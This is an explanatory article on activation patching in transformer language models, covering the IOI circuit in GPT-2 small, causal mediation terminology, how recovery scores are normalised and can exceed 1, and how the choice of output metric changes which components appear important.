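# Measuring the causal importance of components in language model circuits

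## What is compared when a component's causal importance is scored?

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains smaller parts whose outputs a researcher can record and overwrite while the model runs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which of these parts produce a particular behaviour, and how.

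The most common way to measure a component's causal importance is activation patching. The researcher replaces the component's output with the output it produced on a different text, lets the rest of the model run from there, and records how much the final answer changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) still describes this method as a central experimental tool of the field. The score is a difference between two states of the model, so it means little unless one knows what those states were and how the answer was measured.

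### How a transformer adds up its answer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries. Twelve layers then work on these vectors in turn. Each layer computes new vectors at every token position and adds them to the one already there:

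stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's starting vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing. A layer can influence a later layer only by adding something to the stream that the later layer takes in, so people say components "write to" the stream and "read from" it.

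The attention part of a layer consists of heads, with twelve per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. A head moves information between positions. At each position, it compares a vector from that position (the query) with vectors from the same position and all earlier ones (the keys) to compute a set of weights, its attention pattern. It then mixes a third kind of vector (the values) from those positions in proportion to the weights, multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Saying that a head "attends to Mary" means that it puts a large weight on the position of the token "Mary". Code usually handles all the heads of a layer in one multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as running each head separately and adding the results.

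The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a set of neurons, which are simple units with a nonlinear response, and adds their combined output to the stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them gives the probabilities.

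Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, the logits are also a sum, apart from the rescaling. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives this sum for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each with one MLP output and 64 head outputs. Every output is multiplied by the same unembedding matrix and divided by the same scaling factor, so each head and MLP layer adds its own term to the logits. Each can also affect the logits indirectly, because later components take the stream containing its output as input and may change what they add. A head whose own term is tiny can still decide the answer through the later heads that depend on it. Much of the disagreement between importance scores comes from how they treat these direct and indirect effects.

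A component is any part of the model whose output researchers can replace separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components, together with their connections, that someone proposes as the mechanism behind one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit more formally as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, where the nodes are components and the edges are the connections through which one component feeds into another.

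### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues set out to explain a behaviour called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". John, the subject, occurs twice and Mary, the indirect object, occurs once, so picking the name that isn't repeated is enough to get the right answer. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and used only single-token names so that one prediction shows which name the model chose.

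Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's (here, Mary's minus John's). Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so on a prompt where it is exactly 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that parts of the model that merely favour names over other words should raise both logits equally, so their contribution cancels.

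Researchers still use the IOI task, although GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the single-token answer makes success easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with existing literature on the mechanism. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most common benchmark for methods that locate components, and the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model.

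### Three runs on one pair of prompts

The standard procedure needs a second prompt that resembles the first as closely as possible but has a different correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, get one for IOI by changing a single word, the second mention of the subject:

- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (correct answer: Mary)
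- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (correct answer: John)

They then run the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves the outputs of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the output with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that component computes its output afresh from the altered stream.

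Every run uses the same measure, Mary's logit minus John's, which is normally positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one. In an invented example, the two values are +3 and −3, and the component being tested is head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero). In the corrupted run, this head attends mostly to "John" and raises John's logit. In the patched run, its output comes from the clean prompt and raises Mary's logit, while other similar heads keep raising John's. If the logit difference is now −2, the patching effect of head 9.9 is +1. Researchers often divide this effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, here 6, to get a recovery score. They then restore the head to its corrupted state and test the next component, which takes one more run for each component.

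A patch can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. Nanda shows this with a coarser version of the experiment on the same kind of prompt pair, patching the whole residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, only the patch at the second subject, the one word that differs, restores "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token without appearing at any word in between. Patches at words before the second subject have no effect, because those words are identical in both prompts and GPT-2 passes information only forwards through a text. The experiment also can't detect whatever makes the model predict a name next, since the model needs that in both runs.

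Inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. Noising does the reverse. It inserts one component's output from the corrupted run into a run on the clean prompt and measures how far the logit difference falls from +3. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) interpret denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Noising is now the default way to score components, according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, although many explanations of patching, like the one above, start with denoising.

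Ablation is the broader and older practice of replacing a component's output with something uninformative. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, which makes zero an unusual value. They instead used the average output over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a head is passing on some name, but loses which name it is and whether any name occurs twice. They averaged within each template because the same token position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. A third option, resample ablation, inserts the output from another prompt, and is called noising when the researcher has chosen that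 prompt carefully.

### The heads that complete the sentence

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI with 26 heads in seven groups. They compare it to a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any that are repeated, and output the remaining one.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
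| Previous token heads | 2 | the word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Use that copy to find the earlier "John", and signal the repeat by this second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | last token | Fetch the repeat signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
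| Backup name mover heads | 8 | last token | Take over the copying of names when the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | last token | Attend to names as name movers do, but lower their logits |

The researchers found the groups by working backwards from the logits, starting with the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. These heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed a name's vector through a head's weights and then through the unembedding, and counted how often that name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of samples for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the head's weights, the rate was 98% for the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, and 12% for an average head.

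The name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) shape their queries. These heads attend from the last token to the second "John", and patching their influence on the name movers shifted attention back towards the first "John". They pass on the identity of the repeated name and, to a greater extent, the position where it first appeared. The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. This chain fits Nanda's coarser result, in which the decisive information moved from the subject's second mention to the last token at these same layers.

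Wang and colleagues' account covers only attention heads, and their main experiments left the MLP layers intact. The model could still do the task when they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but not when they removed all the MLP layers after the first together. The 26 heads they list therefore rely on other parts of the model, whose role nobody had yet described.

### From mediation analysis to circuits

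The logic of these experiments is older than language models. It comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the ways in which a cause brings about its effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. For the headaches they take aspirin, and aspirin has an influence of its own on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, something that lies on the path between cause and outcome. He distinguishes three quantities:

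- The total effect is the difference in outcome between taking the drug and not taking it, with aspirin use following as it naturally would.
- The natural direct effect is the difference the drug makes if each patient keeps to the amount of aspirin he or she would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the difference that appears if patients do not get the drug but take the aspirin they would have taken with it.

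Pearl's definition of the indirect effect was new. Holding the mediator fixed isolates the direct effect, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct link and leave the indirect one open. Pearl instead set the mediator to the value it would have had in the other situation, which is what a patch does. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in a linear system, but they don't have to in a nonlinear one such as a transformer.

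The last two definitions are hard to apply to people, because they require the same patient both with and without the drug, but a neural network can be run twice. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which studied gender bias. The prompt takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model they used as an illustration gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The relative change, about 93-fold, is the total effect of the edit. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one neuron to the value it takes for "man". In separate experiments on attention in GPT-2 small, they found that intervening on ten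 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave the procedure its three-run form to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. For the corrupted run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, and then they restored one internal state at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers in the middle of the model contributed more to this recovery than attention did. Zhang and Nanda later found a much weaker peak in the MLP layers when they swapped in another real subject instead of adding noise,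 so how sharply the facts appear to be localised depends on the corruption. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the three runs, applying them to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

Meng and colleagues had looked for causally important locations in the model. Wang and colleagues also wanted to find the connections between such locations, so they introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They presented it as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis.

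### Two meanings of "total effect"

The terms direct, indirect and total effect have since acquired a second set of meanings. The papers by Pearl, Vig and Meng treat the input as the cause, so the total effect is that of changing the prompt, and a patched component has an indirect effect because it is a mediator. Papers on ablation tend to treat the component itself as the cause. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replace the output of one layer and call the full resulting change that layer's total effect. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output by the direct path alone, and the indirect effect is the part that travels by all other paths. Lieberum and colleagues define the terms in the same way, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) states that activation patching estimates a component's total effect.

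The same measurement therefore has two names. In the invented example, denoising head 9.9 moved the logit difference from −3 to −2. This +1 is an indirect effect of the change of prompt through head 9.9 in the first vocabulary, where the total effect of the change of prompt is 6, but it is the total effect of head 9.9 in the second. If the head's own term in the final sum had risen by 1.4 and the resulting changes in later components had lowered the logit difference by 0.4, the second vocabulary would give the head a direct effect of +1.4 and an indirect effect of −0.4.

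The two uses of "direct" differ even more. In the first vocabulary, the direct effect is the effect that changing the prompt has through every part of the model except head 9.9. Meng and colleagues found that quantity noisy and uninformative. In the second, it is the part of a component's influence that reaches the output without passing through any later component, and people use this direct effect to rank components. "Patching effect" is a safer name for the whole change because it doesn't commit the writer to either vocabulary.

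A smaller disagreement is over how to define the natural indirect effect. Pearl measures it by withholding the treatment and switching on only the mediator, which corresponds to denoising in patching. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention, due to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, that calls Pearl's quantity the pure indirect effect. They reserve "natural indirect effect" for the effect of switching off only the mediator while the treatment is on, which corresponds to noising. Natural indirect effects reported in two papers may therefore come from patching in opposite directions.

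## What do recovery scores of 0, 1 and more than 1 mean?

A patching effect of 1 logit is large if the clean and corrupted runs differ by 2 logits and small if they differ by 20. Dividing the effect by the clean–corrupted gap puts different prompts and models on one scale. For denoising, the result is the recovery score:

recovery score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a gap of 6. A patch that raises the corrupted run to 1 scores (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.5. A patch that leaves it at −2 scores 0, and one that raises it to 4 scores 1. If the patched run reaches 5.5, the score is 7.5 / 6 = 1.25, and if it falls to −3.5, the score is −0.25. Zhang and Nanda always normalise logit differences this way and write that the score typically lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows scores outside that range.

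The score measures how far the output moved, not whether the answer changed. In this example the two names are equally probable at a score of one third, so the patch that scored 0.5 already makes "Mary" about 2.7 times as probable as "John". If the clean and corrupted values had been 2 and −4, a score of 0.5 would have left "John" more probable. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models compare numbers, tracks the logit of a token that is not an answer to the clean prompt, so a score of 1 there doesn't represent a full effect, and the gap between the clean and corrupted values only sets the scale.

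Noising starts from the clean run, so its natural counterpart is the share of the gap that the patch destroys:

share lost = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

If noising a head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2.5, the share lost is 0.25. Some papers report the same result as 0.75, the share that remains. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses the recovery formula for both noising and denoising, so 1 always means the model behaves as it does in the clean run, and 0 means it behaves as it does in the corrupted run. On this scale, a high denoising score and a low noising score both indicate that a head is important.

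### What scores of 0 and 1 leave open

A score of 0 means that one replacement, made in one corrupted run, did not change the chosen measure. The model may still need the component. A head that writes the same output for both prompts scores 0 even if the model needs that output. If later layers respond only when two heads change together, restoring either one alone scores 0, although restoring both might restore the measure fully. A head can also average 0 while affecting every prompt, for example if it scores 0.4 on half of them and −0.4 on the rest.

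*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images. Patching every attention head, one at a time, revealed several important heads in the language model, but every head in the vision encoder had a recovery of about 0. The language model receives the image only as vectors produced by the encoder, so the encoder almost certainly contributes to the answers. It probably spreads the relevant information over so many heads that patching any single one has no visible effect.

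The recovery score also depends on which token positions are restored. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a head's output to zero at every position, then restores it at some positions and measures the fraction of the damage this undoes. For one head in the first layer of a Llama model, on a task with digits, the score was 1.003 when the output was restored at the prompt positions and −0.019 when it was restored at the answer positions. Someone who patched only the answer positions would have concluded that the head did nothing.

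A score of 1 means that the replacement was enough to restore the clean value, given what the two runs already had in common. Other components might also have been enough. If either of two heads can restore the clean value alone, each scores 1, and their scores add up to 2. Two sites can also both score close to 1 because the same information passes through them, as it does at the second "John" in GPT-2 small's early layers and at the last token in its later ones.

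Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) tested such a chain in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, using two vision-language models that read values off bar charts. They made the corrupted input by swapping two entries in the chart's legend. Restoring the image tokens around those entries recovered as much as 0.981 of the gap in Qwen2.5-VL. In the middle layers, restoring the words in the question that named the data series also brought back the original answer. They then restored the legend and, at a deeper layer, reset the series words to their corrupted state. This weakened the effect of the legend patch, so at least part of that effect had passed through the series words, and adding the two scores would count that part twice.

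A patch can fail even at the right place. The clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it, in which case the later layers cannot use it (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

### Where the score has to be exactly 1

Some patches score 1 in any model. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for two kinds of site, which they call complete cuts:

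- The residual stream at all positions of one layer. The two prompts must have the same length, with matching positions and padding, and each layer must read only what the previous one left in the stream.
- The final state at the last position, after the last layer. Only the final rescaling and the unembedding come after it.

Everything after the cut depends only on the patched states and on things that are the same in both runs, such as the model's weights. The patched run therefore matches the clean run from the cut onwards and gives the clean output.

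A score of 1 at such a site gives no information about what the layer does. Patching all positions at the input of the first layer has the same effect as running the model on the clean prompt. These sites are still useful for checking code, because a score that differs from 1 by more than rounding error means that something is wrong with the experiment.

Most published maps patch a single position in a single layer, where no such guarantee holds. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a film review in which an adjective and a verb carry the sentiment. At layer 2 of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching only one of these words has roughly half the effect of patching every position, because later layers still receive the other word's unpatched activations.

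Recovery scores can also exceed 1. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and the verb together restored 120.3% of the gap at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, with both confidence intervals entirely above 100%. The mixture of clean and corrupted states moved the output further than the clean prompt itself did. This happened in only one of the seven models tested on the task.

### Overshoot and additive shares

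The simplest explanation of overshoot assumes that effects add. If the gap is again 6, and going from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes one head's contribution by +7.5 and the combined contribution of everything else by −1.5, then the head's share is 1.25 and the rest has a share of −0.25. The shares must sum to 1, so one can exceed 1 only if another is negative. Patching the head alone overshoots because the components that partly offset its effect in the clean run are still in their corrupted state.

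Some components of GPT-2 small reduce its performance on the IOI task. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched the model's heads at the last token and found the highest recovery for the name movers 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, and a strongly negative score for head 10.7. It calls 10.7 a backup head, but in the original circuit this is one of the two negative name movers. It also patched the residual stream one position at a time, and the position of the subject's name had a large negative score in the early layers. Patching all the positions in a layer together must give a score of 1, so if the effects add, the scores of the other positions in those layers sum to well over 1.

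A score below 0 or above 1 can mean that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the model, which is how Zhao interprets it. But effects that simply add can also produce a score above 1, as in the example with +7.5 and −1.5. Patching the rest of the same layer distinguishes the two cases. If a site scores 1.25 and the rest of its layer scores −0.25, the effects add. If the rest scores anything else, the two parts interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the state of the other.

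The head-restoration results in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* allow a similar check. Restoring a head at both the prompt and answer positions undoes the ablation, so the joint score must be 1. For the first-layer head, the separate scores of 1.003 and −0.019 sum to 0.984, so the effects are nearly additive. A head in layer 14 scored 0.100 at the prompt positions and 1.189 at the answer positions. These sum to 1.289, so the two groups of positions interact. However, a score well above 1 may reflect a very small effect. Zeroing this head caused total damage of only 0.103, so the surplus of 0.289 corresponds to 0.03 on the original scale.

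### When a part of a state beats the whole

A patch can replace only the part of a component's output that lies along one direction in activation space, leaving the rest unchanged. Researchers do this to find the direction that encodes a concept such as sentiment or grammatical number. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction through training, adjusting it until patching along it makes the model give the other prompt's answer.

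Directions found this way often have a larger effect than the whole state that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the excess comes mostly from the training objective, rather than from the direction isolating the concept from the rest of the state.

Their argument uses two vectors. Δ is the difference between the clean and corrupted states at the patched site. The vector w is the gradient of the logit difference there, which gives the change in the output per unit of movement in each coordinate. To first order, that is, as long as the curvature of the model's response is negligible, the effects are:

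- patching the whole state: w·Δ
- patching along a direction d of length 1: (w·d)(d·Δ)

For any full set of perpendicular directions, the effects of the individual directions sum to the total effect, w·Δ, so the rule of additive shares also holds for the parts of one state. One direction's effect can exceed the total only if the other effects sum to a negative number.

Their two-dimensional example shows that this has little to do with isolating a concept. The change of prompt moves the state by Δ = (1, 0), and w = (1, 1), so the output responds equally to both coordinates. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the state changed. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has the larger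 effect because patching along it also shifts the second coordinate by 0.354, which the change of prompt doesn't move. If w is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on the coordinate that the prompt changed, so patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

An objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will find directions that score more than 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove to first order that it selects the direction with the largest possible average effect. They also tested fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, patching the final state at the last position, where the whole state scores exactly 1. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction could score more than 1. DAS trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, found such a direction in 1,096 of them. Its median score was between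 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that it aimed at the whole state's effect instead of rewarding a larger one, the scores were a median of 3% away from 1.

Inside the network, patching a direction trained in the same way had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The first-order theory is less reliable there. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly by changing how much later heads attended to the patched position. The comparison with the whole state doesn't depend on the theory, since both effects were measured by running the model.

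In 2024 Tigges and colleagues had also reported a score above 100%. A single direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% when they patched it at every position of a layer, although patching the whole state there scores exactly 100%. Taken literally, this means that one dimension of the state contributed more than all of them together. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code from three random starting points and got 114.7%, with a 95% band from 85.0% to 137.4%. The band included 100% in six of the seven models tested and was entirely below 100% in the other. The extra 9.8 points may therefore be only variation between training runs and layers. This case also fits Tanyel and Ayvaz's account of the objective less well than the others do, because the code trained the direction only at the adjective, while the 109.8% came from patching every position.

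A score below 1 can also be inflated. For the verb in the film review, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state moves the answer by 0.09 of the gap, while patching along the trained direction moves it by 0.86. That is about nine times what the network itself passes on from that site. A learned direction therefore needs to be compared with the whole state at the same site, whatever its score.

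### Small and negative gaps

Researchers usually average recovery scores over many pairs of prompts, and a few pairs on which the corruption barely changed the logit difference can dominate the mean. For example, if two pairs have gaps of 6 and 0.1 logits, and patching a head changes the logit difference by 1.5 and 0.2, the scores are 0.25 and 2. Their mean is 1.125, which implies that the head restores more than the whole behaviour. Dividing the mean change by the mean gap instead gives 0.85 / 3.05, or about 0.28.

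The mean of the ratios weights every pair equally, however little there was to restore, while the ratio of the means weights each pair in proportion to its gap. The choice affects how components rank as well as the size of their scores. If the mean gap is positive, the ratio of the means ranks components in the same order as their average effects in logits, because it divides all of those effects by the same number. The mean of the ratios can rank a different component first because of the pairs with the smallest gaps.

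A gap can also be negative, when the model favours the clean answer more on the corrupted prompt than on the clean prompt. Dividing by a negative gap reverses the sign, so a patch that moves the model towards the clean answer gets a negative score and one that moves it away gets a positive score. If the small gap in the example is −0.1 instead of 0.1, the second pair's score goes from 2 to −2 and the mean from 1.125 to −0.875, although the patch has the same effect on the model. The table shows the results of the common remedies in these two cases.

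| Treatment | Second gap is 0.1 | Second gap is −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 1.125 | −0.875 |
| Mean of the ratios, each clipped to between 0 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Keep only pairs with a positive gap | 1.125 | 0.25 |
| Keep only pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of the means | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Mean change, no division | 0.85 logits | 0.85 logits |

Papers from 2026 have not settled on one of these. Nguyen and colleagues average the ratios but discard every pair with a gap below 0.5 logits, because a near-zero denominator would produce unbounded scores that dominate the average. Their threshold also removes all negative gaps. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies how a word's usual meaning interferes with an instruction to use it differently, requires only that the gap be positive. This prevents the sign flip but keeps pairs with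 very small gaps. The rule also excluded some items. Four of the models had 32 usable items each, and the model with the weakest interference had 14. With any such filter, the claim applies only to prompts on which the corruption worked.

Niu and colleagues leave their scores unclipped and report that no gap was smaller than one millionth. That check protects against dividing by almost zero, but a gap of 0.001 would pass it and could still produce a score large enough to dominate an average. They get more protection from keeping only pairs for which both models answer both versions of the question correctly. The preference for the original answer should then be positive in one run and negative in the other, so the gap can hardly be negative. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* also averages the ratios, but it has mean gaps of 10 to 13 logits, so small gaps are less of a concern.

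Clipping each score to between 0 and 1 is a poor fix. In the example, it lowers the mean only from 1.125 to 0.625, which is still more than twice the ratio of the means. It also hides scores above 1 and makes a component that works against the answer look like one that does nothing. Clipping can even make noise look like an effect. A component with scores of 0.2 and −0.2 on two pairs averages 0, but after clipping it averages 0.1.

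Tanyel and Ayvaz use the ratio of the means, and include a task only if the confidence interval for its mean gap lies above zero. This condition matters because positive and negative gaps can cancel and leave even the mean gap close to zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same rule to ratios in general. It first computes the confidence interval for the denominator, and reports the ratio only if that interval excludes zero. The order matters because a ratio can look ordinary even when its denominator is unstable.

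Other papers avoid the division. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) moves percentage recovery to an appendix because one of its scoring functions produces scores in such a narrow range that tiny changes become enormous percentages. Its main results report the fraction of cases in which the patched model still ranks a text by the same author above one by someone else. This fraction always lies between 0 and 1, but it can't show overshoot or a change too small to reverse the order. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) scores each of 1,152 heads by the raw change in logits, averaged over cases and over both directions of patching.

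Averaging recovery scores over both patching directions cancels any push towards the same answer in each, but it doesn't fix a small gap, which is the same size both ways. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses this average. The study took pairs of fine-tuned models, one of which had become safer and the other riskier, and patched activations from each into the other while the model described its own change. Some patches may push towards the word "safer" regardless of which model they come from. That push counts as recovery in one direction and as its opposite in the other, so it cancels in the average.

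The ratio of the means is the safest default for ranking components over a set of prompts, as long as the mean gap is clearly above zero. Reporting the gap in logits alongside the ratio shows whether a score of 1.2 corresponds to 7 logits or 0.1.

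## Which change in the model's output should the score count?

GPT-2 small outputs 50,257 logits for a prompt, and a patching score uses one number computed from them. So far that number has been Mary's logit minus John's. Other studies use the right answer's logit or probability alone, the share of prompts the model gets right, or the distance between two whole output distributions. These choices can rank the same components differently, and one of them can miss a head that makes the right answer less likely.

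### Six measures of one output

Most of the differences between the measures come from one formula. For any token,

log probability = logit − log(sum of e^logit over all tokens)

The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting one log probability from another cancels it and leaves the logit difference. A single log probability includes that term, so it depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary.

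The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. For each token, it multiplies the clean run's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the clean and patched probabilities, and adds up the results. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Zhang and Nanda score a denoising patch by how much it reduces the divergence from the clean run.

| Measure | Responds to | Where it flattens out | What it misses |
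|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Mary's logit relative to John's | Nowhere | Which of the two moved, and all other tokens |
| Single logit | Mary's logit | Nowhere | Whether other logits rose equally |
| Log probability | Mary against the whole vocabulary | Near a probability of 1 | Whether the patch favours Mary or names in general |
| Probability | Mary against the whole vocabulary | Near 0 and near 1 | The same, and harmful components if Mary starts near 0 |
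| KL divergence | Any departure from the clean distribution | Close to the clean run | Which tokens changed |
| Accuracy | Whether Mary ranks first | Everywhere except at the threshold | Any change that leaves the top answer the same |

A score based on the change in a single logit can give credit to components that raise every logit. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, raises Mary's logit by 5 but changes none of the probabilities. Centring the logits on zero helps with this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda call the single-logit measure somewhat unprincipled but find that it tends to work in practice.

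### What 2 logits are worth

Suppose a patch adds 2 to the logit for "Mary" and changes no other logit. The logit difference rises by 2 whatever the starting point, but the changes in the other measures depend heavily on how probable "Mary" already was.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | 1.94 |
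| 25% | 71.1% | 46.1 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.01 |

Log probability works nearly as well as the logit when the answer is improbable, but it is almost useless once the model is confident in the answer. Probability is informative only in the middle of its range. With either measure, a component's score depends on what the other components contribute, even if its own output stays the same.

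Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference because each component's output moves it by a fixed amount, apart from the final rescaling. They concede that this argument fails for a component whose output depends on the logit difference so far. They compare metrics in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the answer jumps around layer 15 and doesn't otherwise change. Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly, but the probability jumps. Both probability and log probability level off in later layers. A reader of the probability plot would conclude that one or two layers account for nearly all of the effect.

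### The 2023 comparison of probability and logit difference

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of metric matters on two previously studied tasks. One was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had used probability as the metric for this task and located the facts at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP outputs at every token position, five adjacent layers at a time. They summed the effects over layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

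| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject in place of the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token is far ahead by one measure and barely ahead by the other. Using noise instead reverses the order, and the middle tokens have the larger total by logit difference. The gap between the measures persisted at other window sizes.

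Probability is a curved function of the logit, which can produce this kind of exaggeration. From a baseline of 3%, raising the logit by 1 adds 4.8 percentage points and raising it by 2 adds 15.6, so doubling the change in logit roughly triples the change in probability. The experiment can't show which ratio is closer to the truth, because nobody knows independently how much each of these tokens contributes to GPT-2 XL's output.

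The IOI task allows a better test, because Wang and colleagues had already found its two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Zhang and Nanda ran 500 prompts, corrupted each one by changing the second name as before, and patched one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative heads, but probability missed 11.10.

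In the corrupted run, the original indirect object had an average probability of only 0.03. A patch can't lower a probability below 0, so no head could score below −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the lower detection threshold at −0.027. To reach it, a head had to reduce the probability from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected even though it removed almost three quarters of the probability.

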